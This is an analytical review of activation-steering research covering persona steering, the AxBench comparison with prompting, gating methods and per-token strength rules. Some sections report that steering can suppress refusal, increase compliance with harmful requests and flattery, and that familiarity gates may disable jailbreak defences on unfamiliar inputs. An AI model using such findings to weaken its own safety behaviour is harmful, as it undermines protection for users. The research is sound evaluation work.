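In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (April 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues show how misleading a total could be. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion weights high or low levels of five personality traits, such as openness and extraversion, by raising some neurons' activations and suppressing others. They then ran six benchmarks with and without steering, using the same questions and no random sampling.

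On average over the four models, all ten personas raised accuracy on IFEval by 10.9 to 15.1 points and lowered it on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Low extraversion lowered BBH accuracy by 39.5 points. The direction of the effect was the same in every model on BBH, but less consistent across models on GPQA, which tests expert knowledge, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning.

Opposite personas moved IFEval and BBH scores in the same direction, so much of the effect may come from altering neurons, regardless of the persona. Changing an equal number of random neurons would have tested this, but Chen and colleagues report no such control. Personality did make some difference, as high openness scored 11.2 points above low openness on average across all the models and benchmarks, and high extraversion scored 10.4 points above low extraversion.

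The loss of other abilities also varied with model size, so a test on one size can't replace a test on another. In five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the effects on BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion and close to noise at 14 billion.

Chen and colleagues also tried choosing personas for each question based on which had solved the most similar earlier question. This appeared to raise accuracy on MuSR from 54.1% to 78.7%. But they counted a question as solved if any of the chosen personas solved it, while the 54.1% came from a single persona. The test also had only 75 questions.

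### AxBench: steering against prompting and fine-tuning

In *AXBENCH*, the best-known comparison of steering with its alternatives, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used 500 concepts, each with 72 examples that expressed it and 72 that did not. They steered two sizes of Gemma 2 while the models answered ordinary instructions that did not mention the concept.

A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others. The table averages the two layers they tested in each model:

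| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains a single steering direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

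The lowest overall score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.24 means that at least three-quarters of the mean-difference answers scored zero on at least one of the three measures. Higher strengths always made answers follow the instruction less well.

The ranking is better evidence about how people find directions than about editing activations in general. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it changes activations, and it nearly matched prompting in the smaller model. The main comparison also tested the ordinary steering methods only with addition, not clamping. Many of the concepts were narrow, and steering tends to do worst on narrow concepts.

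*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that choosing autoencoder features by their effect on the output, and not only by what activates them, nearly tripled the features' steering score in Gemma 2 9B. The new score was about level with ReFT-r1 but still far below prompting. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) goes further and argues that such features can beat simple baselines. However, it chose the best of 20 strengths for each feature by the overall score, whereas prompting had no strength to choose. This gives steering an unfair advantage unless the final scores come from instructions that weren't used to choose the strengths.

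The strongest challenge comes from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), which trained steering to imitate a prompt's effect on each token. The method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a persona test. But when Yang and colleagues tested one version in Gemma 2 9B, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a two-point scale, with an average loss of 0.12 on their normalised measures of side effects. Trained steering can therefore express a concept more strongly than a prompt does, but with more side effects.

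### Side effects on safety

Steering one behaviour can weaken safety behaviours that seem unrelated to it. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They steered the models to suppress refusal, reduce false or unsupported statements, or reduce bias, and measured the effects using 18 sets of questions.

Social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, declined most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against false statements moved political answers to the left in one model and to the right in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering the model to stick to the text it was given also made it more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

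Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average, so a developer who ran only reasoning benchmarks would have missed all of this. The summary measure squares each change, so it counts improvements as well as losses. It shows how much steering changed other behaviors, but only the separate results show whether the model became less safe.

The standard set-up filtered out any combination of layer and strength that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering was often more effective, but its side effects more than doubled in many cases.

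*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found that steering one behaviour changed an average of 22 to 33 of the other 66. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions, so general disturbance to the model can't explain these changes. Some effects were asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

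A new direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal, though developers sometimes check that this similarity is low. The paper's method estimates how a push would spread to later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68–78% of the large effects it flagged. This is accurate enough to help decide which safety tests to run first, but not to replace them.

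### Gates that decide when to steer

A gate limits side effects by turning steering on only for inputs that seem to need it. CAST, for example, steers only if the prompt's activation is similar enough to a stored vector. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar method, SafeSwitch, in which a probe turns on steering towards refusal.

Even an accurate gate will mostly fire by mistake if the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts need steering, and the gate catches 95% of them but fires on 5% of the rest. It will fire correctly 95 times and wrongly 495 times. AxBench shows the same problem in its tests of concept detection. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the F1 score of mean-difference detectors fell from 0.92 when half the examples contained the concept to 0.71 when about 1% did.

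In tests by Siu and colleagues, a gate like CAST's greatly reduced the side effects of suppressing refusal. It worked badly for steering against bias, where it fired too often because questions about bias resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the gate.

Dalili and colleagues built a gate from familiarity. It measures the distance ρ from the prompt's activation to its 32nd nearest neighbour among the examples of unwanted behaviour, and multiplies the push by

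g = 1/(1 + (ρ/r)²⁰⁰)

where r is a reference distance. They added this gate to several methods for steering Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness. Each cell gives the result without the gate and then with it:

| Steering | Truthful and informative answers (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Mean difference | 61.0 / 58.6 | 15.8 / 48.9 | 59.8 / 61.6 |
| Rotation (SphericalSteer) | 63.5 / 61.7 | 1.0 / 47.3 | 45.5 / 61.6 |
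| Their own method (COBRAS) | 68.1 / 63.6 | 1.3 / 47.7 | 48.5 / 61.6 |

The gate restored nearly all the lost ability and kept most of the gain in truthfulness. But its exponent of 200 makes it almost an on-off switch. Steering keeps 88% of its strength at a distance 1% below r and only 12% at 1% above. Raising r from the 98th percentile of the distances between examples to the 99.5th cut COBRAS's accuracy on GSM8K from 47.5% to 11.6%.

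The setting did not transfer between models either. In Mistral 7B, the 98th percentile preserved GSM8K performance but raised truthfulness only from 36.9% without steering to 42.7%, because the gate blocked most of the steering needed. Steering without a gate reached 66.4% in the main test.

A second gate, which ranks each prompt's familiarity against a set of reference prompts, changes more gradually. In Llama, it cut steering to an average of 7% of full strength on GSM8K and to zero on MMLU, although neither benchmark was used to set the gate. On two sets of trivia questions, it cut steering only to 50% and 31%. The trivia questions used the same prompt format as the truthfulness questions, while GSM8K and MMLU did not, so the gate may partly respond to the format. Putting mathematics problems into the truthfulness format would test this.

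A familiarity gate also turns steering off for harmful inputs that look unfamiliar. That is acceptable when steering changes style, but dangerous when it defends against jailbreaks. A fair test therefore needs both unfamiliar inputs that require steering and unfamiliar inputs that don't, all in the same format. Both gates are set at the end of the prompt, so neither can respond to later drift.

### Strength that adapts to each token

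Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues replace the single decision with one for every token, as they explain in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2026). Their method can adjust almost any steering rule. If T(h) is the activation after full steering, it computes

h ← h + g(h)(T(h) − h)

where g(h) is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the token belongs to unwanted text. They trained a classifier for each layer on only 32 toxic and 32 ordinary sentences.

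The comparison used settings that kept MMLU within 3% of its original score and perplexity within 5%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, toxicity fell from 29.4% to 14.2% with mean-difference addition, to 9.8% when the addition's strength was adaptive, and to 11.1% with CAST. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 18.5% to 4.5% with mean-difference addition and 3.5% with adaptive strength, but only to 14.1% with CAST.

The toxic test prompts came from a different collection than the training sentences, so the classifiers transferred to at least one new source of text. A classifier stuck at 0.5 steers every token at half strength, whether or not the token needs it. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues see this return to ordinary steering when a classifier is poor as an advantage, but it fails to protect the model's other abilities.

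This rule makes a clamp move the projection only part of the way to its set value. If the projection is 2, the set value is 6 and g is 0.5, the projection ends at 4. A gated clamp therefore no longer guarantees that the projection stays at its set value.

Heyman and Vandeputte get the strength for each token from how a prompt changes the activations. They run the same answer through the model with and without a steering prompt, and the difference is the push that the prompt gave each token. Some tokens received a strong push and others almost none. They then train a direction z and a strength rule together:

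h ← h + α·max(0, h·w + b)z

Here w and b determine how strongly to push each token, and α adjusts the overall strength. This pattern differs from both addition and clamping, and may explain part of prompting's advantage. The strength still depends on a linear reading of the activation, so text unlike the training answers could make the push too strong or prevent it entirely.

### Protecting the activations of ordinary tasks

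AlphaSteer builds the protection into the steering rule itself. In simplified form, it replaces the fixed vector with a matrix D and computes

h ← h + Dh

It learns D while keeping Dh close to zero for ordinary activations h, so they lie approximately in D's null space (the vectors D maps to zero). Ordinary inputs then pass through almost unchanged without a separate gate.

Suppose that ordinary activations vary only in their first number, as in (5, 0) and (3, 0), and that D multiplies the second number by a steering direction v. These activations get no push, while a harmful prompt at (5, 2) gets a push of 2v. But a harmless task missing from the ordinary examples might have an activation of (4, 3), which would get a push of 3v, more than the harmful prompt. So the method protects only tasks that resemble the examples. Real activations also vary at least slightly in almost every direction,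 so the method has to treat small variations as zero.

AlphaSteer learns a matrix, which has far more weights than a vector, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues warn that it can overfit when examples are scarce. In their toxicity test, it did worse than plain mean-difference addition in both Qwen 2.5 7B (16.3% against 14.2%) and Gemma 2 2B (6.9% against 4.5%). A useful check before relying on this kind of protection is to leave one type of ordinary task out of the examples and measure how far steering moves that task's activations.
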